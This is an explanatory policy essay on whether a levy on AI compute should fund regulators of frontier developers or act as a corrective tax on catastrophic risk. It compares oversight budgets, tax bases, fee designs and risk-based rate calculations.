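# Should a levy on AI compute raise money or reduce risk?

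## What is a compute levy, and what are its two purposes?

A compute levy is a compulsory charge based on how much computing power a company uses, buys or owns. In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips that provide this power, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs), hours of chip time or money. People propose a levy for two different reasons. Some want a small, steady charge to fund public supervision of AI developers, perhaps through an international agency. Others want a charge high enough to slow the companies racing to build the most capable systems, because the winner would take the profit while exposing everyone to the danger.

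### Where the compute goes

A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time, uses its chips mainly for training, experiments, and inference. In training, the chips process a huge body of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, until it predicts the data well. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test methods before committing to a large run. Inference is running a finished model to answer users, and its output comes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Training and experiments together make up research and development (R&D) compute.

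Outsiders know only roughly how AI companies divide their compute between research and customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) published a sample of the disclosure they want companies to make, with 64 percent of compute going to capabilities research and 19 percent to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) found from one developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. The sample's figures are illustrative and the accounts cover only one company, but if the true split is similar, a tax on what customers use would miss most of the compute.

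Companies also move chips between uses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that Gan quotes. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research, and a law that exempted safety research and charged capabilities research would need someone to make that distinction.

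### Why compute attracts taxation

Spending on compute is high, so a levy would have a large tax base. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) compares the research firm Gartner's forecast of $7 trillion in industry spending on AI infrastructure through 2030 with its estimate of only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Given that gap, investment could fall for reasons unrelated to the tax, so receipts might not be steady.

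Compute can also be counted. Chips are physical objects, data centres have electricity bills, and AI providers already track tokens in order to charge for them. There is no way to measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, or to measure a model's capability in a form that a tax office could use.

Finally, the supply chain from raw material to finished model has few companies in it. A single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Tax authorities like to collect from a small number of companies, which is why they collect fuel duty from refineries and depots rather than from motorists.

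What exactly to count is a separate decision, and it changes who pays and what they can do to pay less.

| Tax base | What the tax office counts | Likely payer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI processors bought, imported or owned | Data-centre owners, chip importers | Charges a chip the same whatever it runs |
| Operations | FLOP performed, in total or in one training run | Developers | Needs reliable records from inside the data centre |
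| Spending on compute | Money paid for chip time and cloud services | Developers and other buyers | Companies with their own data centres buy less of it |
| Data-centre electricity | Kilowatt-hours | Data-centre operators | Mixes AI with other computing |
| Tokens | Text that models process for users | AI providers or their customers | Misses training |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes several of these weaknesses. It points out that a charge on purchases of data-centre time encourages large firms to build their own data centres. Charging for internal use as well would address this, but such a charge only makes sense per unit, because internal use has no sale price. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) warns that each company defines its own tokens, so the same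 prompt can produce different counts on different models. With a tax on tokens, Congress would therefore be taxing a unit that the taxpayer controls. The same brief notes that electricity from a data centre's own generators may never pass through a utility's meter.

The public debate often blurs these bases. In *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, for instance, Reason Foundation expects a tax on computing resources to be measured in tokens. Proposals to charge for operations, the base closest to people's concerns about frontier training, are comparatively rare. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions operations as one possible base, alongside electricity and carbon emissions. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) has no heading for them, though its proposals range from data-centre water fees to a tax on robotaxis.

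### Six terms from public finance

The arguments for and against a levy rely on a small vocabulary.

- The tax base is the thing that the law measures and charges. For a petrol duty it is litres of petrol.
- The rate is the amount due per unit of the base, such as 50 cents a litre or 20 percent of a price.
- Elasticity is the percentage by which use of something falls when its price rises by one percent. If developers bought 5 percent less compute after a 10 percent price rise, the elasticity would be about 0.5.
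- An external cost is the part of an activity's harm that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The classic case is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' houses.
- A corrective tax matches that external cost, so that whoever chooses the activity bears all of it. If a tonne of smoke does $50 of damage to the neighbours, the tax is $50 a tonne. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920.
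- A user fee is a charge on an industry that pays for the industry's own regulator. Tobacco companies in the United States pay fees that support tobacco regulation by the Food and Drug Administration.

Writers use the term "user fee" in different ways. *AI Cap-and-Trade* counts sugar and alcohol taxes as user fees and values them because they change behaviour, which makes user fees hard to distinguish from corrective taxes. Faivre and Cen keep the narrower meaning given above, which is more useful because it separates charges meant to pay for something from charges meant to discourage something. A compute levy that is a user fee in this narrower sense, with a rate only high enough to pay for supervising developers, is an oversight charge.

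### Three purposes, two of them in dispute

Faivre and Cen find three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity by putting a price on it, to fund the state's capacity to regulate, and to redistribute gains and costs that fall unevenly. The third includes compensating residents whose electricity bills rise or retraining workers who lose their jobs. It raises separate questions about who profits from AI and is a side issue here. Deciding whether a compute levy should raise money or reduce risk means choosing between the first two reasons.

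A corrective levy works by changing what the payer does. A developer that faces a price on compute can use less of it, switch to another method, or pass the cost to customers, who then buy less. Any of these may serve the purpose, but switching does so only if the new method is less harmful and not merely untaxed. A corrective tax therefore needs a base that the payer can reduce and a rate close to the harm that one more unit does to others. Faivre and Cen concede that governments often cannot estimate that harm. A rate that is too low leaves part of the harm unpriced, while one that is too high suppresses worthwhile activity.

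A charge to fund regulatory capacity is much easier to design. It can be based on any sensible measure of the activity that needs oversight, such as frontier training compute. The rate can be set without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. It should be just high enough to cover the budget, because here any change in the payer's behaviour is an unwanted side effect.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, gives the clearest account of the external cost that a corrective levy on frontier AI would address. In its model, each developer gains commercially from being first to reach a very advanced system, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. A developer deciding how fast to go therefore counts its own share of the extra danger but ignores what it adds to its rivals' danger. In an illustrative scenario with three developers, racing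 gets them through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, while under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit it would take 69. The scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the months are not a forecast. The rule counts only the developers' own losses, and losses to the rest of the world would be additional.

Gan also finds that competition to be first explains more of the hurry than the ignored danger does. This complicates the case for a corrective levy, because the textbook remedy addresses uncounted harm but doesn't address the reward for winning.

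### From robots to compute

The idea began with concern about jobs. In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots to make up for the labour they displaced. Economists then spent several years studying whether tax systems favour machines over workers, and whether a robot could be a taxable person. South Korea adopted what is known in the literature as the first robot tax, but it changed a tax credit for investment in automation and did not tax robots themselves.

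A proposal with a different aim appeared in 2023, when two entrants in an AI governance hackathon posted a plan on an online forum to tax training data. They wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a human's, and to leave narrow and harmless models alone. With *P* for the number of parameters in a model, *D* for the bytes of data it trains on and *γ* for a price, their formula in its simplest form was

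charge = max(*P* × *D* × *γ* − allowance, 0).

The allowance spares small projects. Anyone who trains an existing model further pays the difference between the charge on the final model and the charge on the starting one, which stops developers from escaping the tax by training in many small steps. The proposers' example sets a target charge of $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. With no allowance, that gives a price of about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte of data. At the same price, a small model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents. The number of operations in a training run grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by data, so this tax is very nearly a compute levy. The proposers calculate that the large model's bill would be 200 times the cost of training it.

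One reader on the forum objected that risk may not rise in proportion to compute, which is still a problem for every corrective levy on compute. A flat price per unit of carbon makes sense because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one. But the first company to train a model beyond the frontier may add a great deal of risk, while the tenth to train a similar model a year later may add almost none, even though both use comparable amounts of compute. The reader also doubted that a price was the right tool for an industry with perhaps five serious contenders, since a government could simply require a permit.

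By 2026 the subject had moved into ordinary politics, and the debate was again mostly about jobs. "It really has become much more mainstream in the last three months," the economist Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that spring, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Public budgets explain much of the interest. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour (Korinek and Lockwood, *The future of tax policy*, 2026). Other governments also worry about how to pay for welfare if wages shrink (Bloomberg Government, *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*).

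Most proposals before American lawmakers would help displaced workers, recover the local costs of data centres or give the public a share of the profits, as Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Catastrophic risk hardly features in these proposals. Ramzanali lists the aims of AI taxation as securing fair contributions, addressing community costs, reducing layoffs and speculative investment, and checking concentrated power. Faivre and Cen include catastrophe among the eight kinds of external cost they review, but call its probability and expected harm inherently speculative. They work out detailed tax designs only for lost payroll tax and for data centres.

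### The two positions

Some people want a levy to raise money because legislatures have passed AI laws that depend on monitoring, audits and expert staff, which annual budgets may not fund. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the sector would give regulators a steadier source of funds, collected through existing systems. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, ended a 2025 paper on spending against existential risk by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.) A modest charge can also win support from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Critics can reply that a developer will pay it and carry on as before.

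Some people want a levy to slow AI down because they think carrying on as before is the problem. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a remark that *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* quotes disapprovingly. The hackathon plan remains one of the few worked-out taxes aimed at catastrophic risk instead, and people who share its aim have mostly turned to other tools. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four limits or mandates to slow development, including a temporary pause and minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) does use the tax code, but chiefly through credits that would make safety research pay. A price has two advantages over a limit: it lets each developer cut compute where doing so costs least, and it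 gives developers a reason to keep cutting however much they have already given up.

Some critics reject any tax on compute, whatever its purpose, including ITIF in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) and Korinek and Lockwood, who compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue more narrowly that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue, because a tax that sharply cuts AI use also shrinks its own base.

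Two rates show how far apart the positions are. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and, for illustration, its demand has an elasticity of 0.5 at every price. A levy of 0.1 percent of spending raises about $10 million and reduces the developer's compute use by 0.05 percent, which is too little to notice. A levy of 100 percent doubles the price, so the developer uses about 29 percent less compute and pays roughly $7.1 billion in tax.

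However, the low rate would raise too little for some who want revenue. In Jones's model, the right level of spending on AI risk is at least 1 percent of US national income, which Gilson (2026) reports as over $310 billion a year. A 0.1 percent levy would raise that sum only if taxable compute spending reached $310 trillion a year.

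## How small a charge would pay for oversight?

An oversight charge has a far smaller bill to cover than the $310 billion a year that Jones's model implies for spending on AI risk. One division gives the rate:

rate = overseer's annual budget ÷ annual value of the tax base.

A levy of 0.1 percent would fund an agency that costs $50 million a year if the companies it supervises spend $50 billion a year on compute. Both figures are uncertain. No country has a long record of running a full regulator for frontier AI, so the budget must be estimated from smaller or older bodies. The amount of spending subject to the levy depends on whose spending the law counts.

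### What oversight costs now

The United States, home to most frontier developers, spends little on oversight. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, got up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Faivre and Cen. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, put the figure at $11.0 million in budget slides from June 2026 and asked for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027.

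Britain spends several times as much. Its AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The science ministry, DSIT, plans to spend £60 million a year on it from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The full cost is higher, because the institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. An agency without that access would have to rent chips to test models.

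People who want an international agency usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 as €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million pays for verification. The rest goes to nuclear power, medical and farming uses, safety and administration. With its share of management costs included, verification comes to about €219 million, or $250 million, which is a better guide to the cost of an AI inspectorate than the full regular budget.

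| Body | Annual budget | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10–11 million | $10–11 million |
| CAISI, request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | $28 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, from 2026/27 | £60 million | about $80 million |
| IAEA, verification only | €171 million | about $197 million |
| IAEA, regular budget | €442 million | about $508 million |
| IAEA, everything planned, including work without funding | €759 million | about $873 million |

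(Conversions use $1.33 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.)

Governments agreed to pay these sums, but the work may need more. The IAEA's staff proposed a budget that kept pace with prices, but member states froze it in cash terms, cutting 3.8 percent a year from the proposal. Another €187.6 million of planned work for 2026 depends on voluntary contributions. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) says the agency will probably need more money to meet its legal duties on inspection.

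*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) uses the budgets of 20 international organisations, sorted by function, to estimate what an AI body would cost. The cheapest function is building scientific consensus, at $5 million to $50 million a year. The climate panel IPCC does this for $10 million, but it relies on volunteers and reports every five to seven years. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so an AI panel would have to pay its experts. Enforcing standards, as the IAEA does, and coordinating policy among governments would each cost $50 million to $500 million. Managing systemic risks and responding to crises would cost $100 million to $1 billion, because AI could cause harm in many sectors and each needs its own specialists. Joint research and sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, which are not forms of oversight, would each cost $1 billion to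 $10 billion.

Each of Curl's ranges spans a factor of ten, so they are only rough estimates and can't replace a costed plan. Curl also doubts that money is the main obstacle to an enforcement body. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and Curl sees little reason for them to give power to an international agency when they can set standards and export controls among themselves. Even if a levy paid for inspectors, governments would still have to agree to admit them.

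Staffing costs offer another check. The British institute spends £66 million a year and has just over 100 technical staff, so it costs up to £660,000 per technical employee, including grants, management and its other work. If a regulator placed 20 evaluators inside each of five frontier developers, those 100 evaluators would cost about $88 million a year at the British ratio. That is close to the institute's whole budget and well above CAISI's request.

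### How much spending there is to charge

The widest base for a charge is all industry spending on chips and data centres. Gartner's forecast of $7 trillion through 2030 implies an average of more than $1 trillion a year. Much of that hardware will run ordinary services for customers, and much of it belongs to companies that don't train frontier models.

A levy with a narrower base would cover only the leading AI companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts the annual capital spending of top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. Five companies at the bottom of that range would together spend $95 billion a year. The figures date from mid-2025 and spending has risen since, so $100 billion is a cautious estimate of the five companies' combined spending in 2026.

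The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate frontier developers, defines a still narrower category of spending, "AI-related development expenditures", and uses it to decide which companies the bill covers. The category includes spending on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A "very large frontier developer" must have spent at least $10 billion on these things over three years and had revenue above $5 billion. Five companies that only just qualified would together spend about $17 billion a year on average.

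That definition has two drawbacks as a tax base. It includes researchers' salaries as well as compute, and it covers security and evaluation, so the charge would fall on safety work too. At a rate of 0.1 percent neither drawback matters much, since a developer that spends $500 million on safety would owe $500,000 for it. The definition does leave out the cost of serving customers, which keeps the charge on the activity regulators most want to watch.

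### The rates

The small budget in the table is CAISI's 2027 request, and the large one is the IAEA's regular budget. The medium budget is $100 million, a little more than Britain spends.

| Annual budget | Five developers at the legal minimum ($17 billion) | Five large companies ($100 billion) | All AI infrastructure ($1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: $28 million | 0.17% | 0.028% | 0.003% |
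| Medium: $100 million | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| IAEA-sized: $508 million | 3% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The only rate above 1 percent is 3 percent, which combines the largest budget with a base that is almost certainly too small. Even that rate would reduce compute use by only about 1.5 percent, using the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier for illustration. A charge of 0.1 percent would be enough for the medium budget on the middle base. An advanced AI chip rents for a few dollars an hour, so this charge would add less than a cent per hour.

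Koivula and Tlaie reach a similar rate by different reasoning. They want frontier companies to pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund for independent safety assessments. That comes to $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare with the average audit fees of large listed American companies. Five companies would contribute between $50 million and $250 million in total. A fund at the upper end could pay for inspections on the scale of the IAEA's verification work.

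Charging for each audit would raise much less. Curl estimates that 45 companies able to build their own large models could each pay about $200,000 a year, or roughly $10 million in total. That would cover CAISI's 2026 budget but only 2 percent of an IAEA-sized one. A flat fee would also charge the smallest of the 45 companies as much as the largest.

### Fix the rate, or fix the total?

A legislature can fix either the rate of the levy or the revenue it raises, and the other will vary. At a fixed rate of 0.1 percent, $100 billion of taxable spending raises $100 million. If spending falls by 40 percent, the regulator gets $60 million. If spending doubles instead, the regulator gets $200 million, whether or not it can use the money.

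An apportioned fee starts from the total. If *T* is the budget, *c* is one company's compute and *C* is the compute of all the companies that pay, then

fee = *T* × *c* ÷ *C*.

A company with 30 percent of the compute pays 30 percent of the budget. If total spending falls by 40 percent, the regulator still collects its $100 million, and the effective rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 percent. Stable funding suits a regulator because its work doesn't shrink when investment falls, and a company short of money may even need closer watching.

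Apportionment also has less effect on how much compute companies buy. A developer that buys more compute raises its own share, but it also enlarges the total over which the budget is spread. The fee on its next dollar of compute is therefore *T* ÷ *C* × (1 − its share). A company with 40 percent of the compute pays 60 percent of the average rate on each additional dollar. That suits an oversight charge, but it would be a defect in a corrective tax, because the largest developers would have the weakest incentive to slow down.

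The fixed rate has one advantage. The fund grows with the industry, which Koivula and Tlaie give as a reason for their design. The overseer has more work when there are more developers, more models and more dangerous capabilities, and under an apportioned fee somebody has to raise the total to cover it. A fixed total is also awkward when only a few companies pay. If one of five equal payers leaves, the other four each owe 25 percent more.

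American tobacco regulation shows that a regulator can keep collecting a fixed total from a shrinking market. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 set the sum that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects from the industry each year, starting at $85 million and rising to $712 million for 2019 and every year after. The FDA divides the sum among classes of product, then among companies by their share of each class. Cigarette sales in the United States have fallen considerably since 2009, but this doesn't reduce the total.

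Two features of that law would cause problems if an AI levy copied them. Congress didn't link the $712 million to inflation, so its real value falls every year. Congress also listed the classes of product subject to the charge, and the list didn't include electronic cigarettes, which later became a large part of the regulator's work. An AI law that charged only for large training runs could have a similar gap if developers made their next gains by other means.

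The European Union sets its supervision fee by formula instead of charging a fixed sum. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission estimates each year the cost of supervising online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It divides the bill among them mainly by number of users, and no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income.

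Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions themselves, when the law required a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court did not reject the principle of charging platforms for their own supervision, and it let the fees stand for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the error. For a compute levy, the equivalent dispute would be over how to count compute, and the safest place to set the method is in the statute or in a regulation that the statute expressly calls for.

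Another problem with the cap on the European fee is that it depends on profit. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing and the others cover its share, which Meta complained about. Several frontier developers have run losses for years while spending billions on compute, so copying the European cap could exempt some of the companies that most need supervision. A cap on each company's share of the total would avoid this.

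An international agency could apply the same formula to countries. The IAEA divides its budget among member states on a scale derived from the United Nations' own, and gives some members partial relief from inspection costs. Curl prefers a measure tied to the organisation's subject. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. For an AI agency, the natural measure would be each country's share of AI compute. The United States would then owe most of the budget, and its refusal to pay could close the agency. Curl suggests capping what any member owes and keeping voting rights separate from payments.

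### Which AI laws charge fees?

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with frontier AI laws. New York's law, the RAISE Act, assigns oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. The amended act appears to require large frontier developers to pay in the same way, each covering a share of the office's costs. If so, the payment is an apportioned oversight charge, though the state need not base the shares on compute.

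Congress has mostly relied on ordinary budgets. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and also let it charge fees, according to a summary from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still vote the money each year, so the fees would have been more dependable.

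Most of this disappeared when the draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists the duties the bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days the office would have to write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for licensing auditors. It would also receive incident reports and advise on emergency orders to suspend a model. The July text authorises no money for this work, and the power to charge fees covers little more than the cost of handling developers' disclosure statements.

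By December, a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act were competing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three bills on powers, liability and timing, but don't discuss who would pay. The bills would need very different budgets. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The other two would leave most testing to independent organisations, so the regulator itself could be smaller. The staffing estimate above suggests that the SAFE AI Act needs nearer $100 million than $10 million. Without a source of funds, its regulator would lack the money to use its powers.

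### Who controls an overseer that the industry pays for?

A regulator funded by an industry may come to see that industry as its customer. American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and every five years the agency negotiates with them over the fees and how fast it will review applications. Faster reviews may benefit patients, but the negotiations give the companies a say in the agency's priorities that they would not otherwise have. Frontier AI has so few large developers that one of them could supply a third or more of a regulator's income.

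Koivula and Tlaie show how private auditors can be compromised, using the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud when reporting them might have lost it a valuable client. Enron was free to take its business elsewhere. A company can't do that with a compulsory charge, which is one reason to prefer a levy to voluntary support or to contracts between developers and their auditors. Curl makes a similar argument about governments. More than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus emergency because it feared losing China's. Curl concludes that an AI agency should be able to perform its core functions without any voluntary money.

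Companies would pay into the shared fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, but the independent non-profit organisation running it would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. No assessor would depend on a single client, but the companies would still be contributing by agreement, and could collectively stop paying if they disliked the assessments. Making contributions compulsory would prevent this and effectively turn them into an oversight charge.

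American policy is moving towards direct payment instead. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have developers hire and pay their own auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, neither side could hold a financial interest in the other. The organisations licensed to assess the largest developers would also have to disclose their funding sources, and would lose their licences if they stopped being independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another forum post on the bill, adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors remained independent. These rules would help, but developers could still choose a lenient auditor from the approved list.

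A public regulator is best protected from the influence of the companies it charges when it cannot negotiate any part of the fee with them. The legislature can set the total for several years at a time, link it to inflation and reserve the money for oversight, and a published formula can divide the total among the companies. Funding the regulator from taxes instead would not remove the companies' influence, because they could still lobby the committee that votes on its budget.

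## How high would a tax have to be to match the risk?

A government can set an oversight charge from the regulator's budget alone, but a corrective tax has to match the harm that one more unit of compute does to others. For frontier AI, most of that harm is a small chance of an enormous loss, so the government has to estimate how likely that loss is.

### Deriving the rate

A developer buys compute until the last unit earns only what it costs. Write *p* for the price of a unit and *b* for what one more unit earns, which falls as the developer uses more. The developer stops where

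*b* = *p*.

If each unit also does harm worth *e* to other people, the right place to stop comes earlier, where

*b* = *p* + *e*.

A tax of *e* per unit raises the developer's own cost to *p* + *e*, so it stops in the right place without any instruction about how much to buy. When the harm is a chance of catastrophe,

tax per unit = probability that the unit adds × loss to others if the catastrophe happens.

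The formula leaves out the developer's own loss, which the developer already has reason to avoid. This adjustment is tiny, since a company worth $1 trillion would bear a thousandth of a $1,000 trillion loss.

Instead of a tax, courts could make companies pay for harm after it happens. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios this kind of liability works better than restrictions set in advance. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because the company responsible couldn't pay the damages, whereas a tax is collected while the company still can. As an essay in Noema explains, damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company, so a still larger disaster would cost it nothing more.

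### One training run, three tax bills

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a training run costs $1 billion and that a catastrophe would do $1,000 trillion of harm.

| Probability that the run adds | Expected harm, and so the tax | Tax as a share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $1 million | 0.1% |
| One in a million | $1 billion | 100% |
| One in ten thousand | $100 billion | 10,000% |

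If the risk is one in a billion, the corrective tax equals the 0.1 percent charge that would pay for a medium-sized regulator, so a single levy could both raise money and reduce risk. At one in a million, the tax doubles the cost of the run. At one in ten thousand, it is high enough to effectively ban the run.

People can also disagree about the size of the loss. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of roughly $10 million that US agencies put on a life. At that value, $1,000 trillion equals 100 million deaths. The deaths of all 8 billion people would come to $80,000 trillion, which would make every tax in the table 80 times higher. Counting future generations would raise the taxes further. But a factor of 80 is much smaller than the factor of 100,000 between the lowest and highest probabilities in the table.

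Experience will not narrow the risk estimates much. If *n* training runs pass without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the chance per run at about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. After a thousand harmless runs, the chance could still be as high as 0.3 percent, which implies a tax of $3 trillion on a $1 billion run. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take 3 million harmless runs. The rule also assumes that every run carries the same risk, whereas the usual worry about frontier models is that the next one will be unlike its predecessors.

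Forecasters publish estimates of the total risk. Dividing one of these by the spending that would create the risk gives an average rate, although the formula calls for the risk added by the next unit. The table does this for Gartner's forecast of $7 trillion for all AI infrastructure through 2030, and for $500 billion, which is five years of spending by five large developers at a combined $100 billion a year. It again values the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The highest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and applies only if developers go at full speed.

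| Total risk | Source of the estimate | Average rate on $7 trillion | Average rate on $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Jones, low case | 14% | 200% |
| 1% | Jones, baseline | 140% | 2,000% |
| 10% | Upper median in surveys of AI researchers | 1,400% | 20,000% |
| 75% | AI Futures Project, as used by Gan | 11,000% | 150,000% |

The estimates cover different periods and somewhat different disasters, so the rates are rough. Still, the lowest rate is 140 times the 0.1 percent oversight charge. Someone would have to put the total risk at less than one in 100,000 to justify a corrective rate near 0.1 percent on the wider base.

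Jones's model of how much to spend on reducing the risk is just as sensitive. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of national income a year. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the best level falls to 8.3 percent. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the best level is zero, because the lives saved would no longer be worth the money.

### The cost of hurrying rivals

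Compute causes a different kind of harm when it puts pressure on rivals. A developer that buys more chips improves its own chance of being first and worsens everyone else's. Normally nobody would tax that, because the winner gains what the losers lose. In this race, however, hurrying also increases the danger they all share. Gilson reports that Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

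The racing model's figures imply a tax, though Gan does not propose one. With three developers and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of a developer's stake in the future: 0.25 points from getting the returns sooner and 2.5 points from better odds of winning. At the pace that is best for all three jointly, the added danger from arriving a month earlier reduces their combined stakes by 0.25 percent of one developer's stake. The developer who hurries bears only a third of that loss.

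To keep a developer at the joint pace, a tax would have to take about 2.7 percent of its stake for each month gained. Only 0.17 percentage points of that would cover the danger to rivals, and the other 2.5 would offset the reward for overtaking them. For a stake of $1 trillion, the tax would be about $27 billion for each month gained, before any charge for harm to people outside the industry.

Even the part of the tax that cancels the reward for speed depends on the assumed danger. Gan infers the size of that reward from an assumption that racing developers put half their compute into capabilities research despite the risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, developers have less danger to deter them, so a weaker reward is enough to explain the same behaviour, and the tax falls to about 0.5 percent of the stake per month. Competition then accounts for 44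 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing instead of 65 percent, and the danger that developers ignore matters more. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed.

### Why harm does not track operations

The forum reader who replied to the 2023 hackathon plan, doubting that risk rises in step with compute, also suggested a levy that rises with a model's distance above the current frontier. In the reader's example, the levy applies only to models with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the leading model, and it is proportional to the excess.

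The same rule could be based on compute. If the largest existing run used 100 units, the threshold would be 30 units. A 25-unit run would not be taxed, a 100-unit run would be taxed on 70 units, and a 200-unit run would be taxed on 170. Once somebody finished the 200-unit run, the threshold would rise to 60 units, and a 100-unit run would be taxed on only 40. The developer with the largest run would pay the most. Each developer would also have a reason to let someone else set the next record, because that would lower the tax on everyone else's runs.

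Later models still carry risk. Gan divides the danger into step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and state hazard, which builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Each makes up half of the total in the full-speed scenario. A levy on distance above the frontier would charge for the step hazard but miss much of the state hazard.

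A flat rate per unit of compute would match the risk poorly even in that model, where danger rises smoothly with capability. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, so developers use about a third of the period's total in those 3 months. The danger per unit of compute is then roughly six times what it was in the first 15 months, and a tax that matched it would have to rise just as steeply.

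Safety research also uses compute, and taxing it can increase the risk. In Gan's companion model of how one developer divides its chips, a regulator lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent by moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. A flat levy would tax that compute at the same rate as the research that creates the danger, unless inspectors could tell the two apart.

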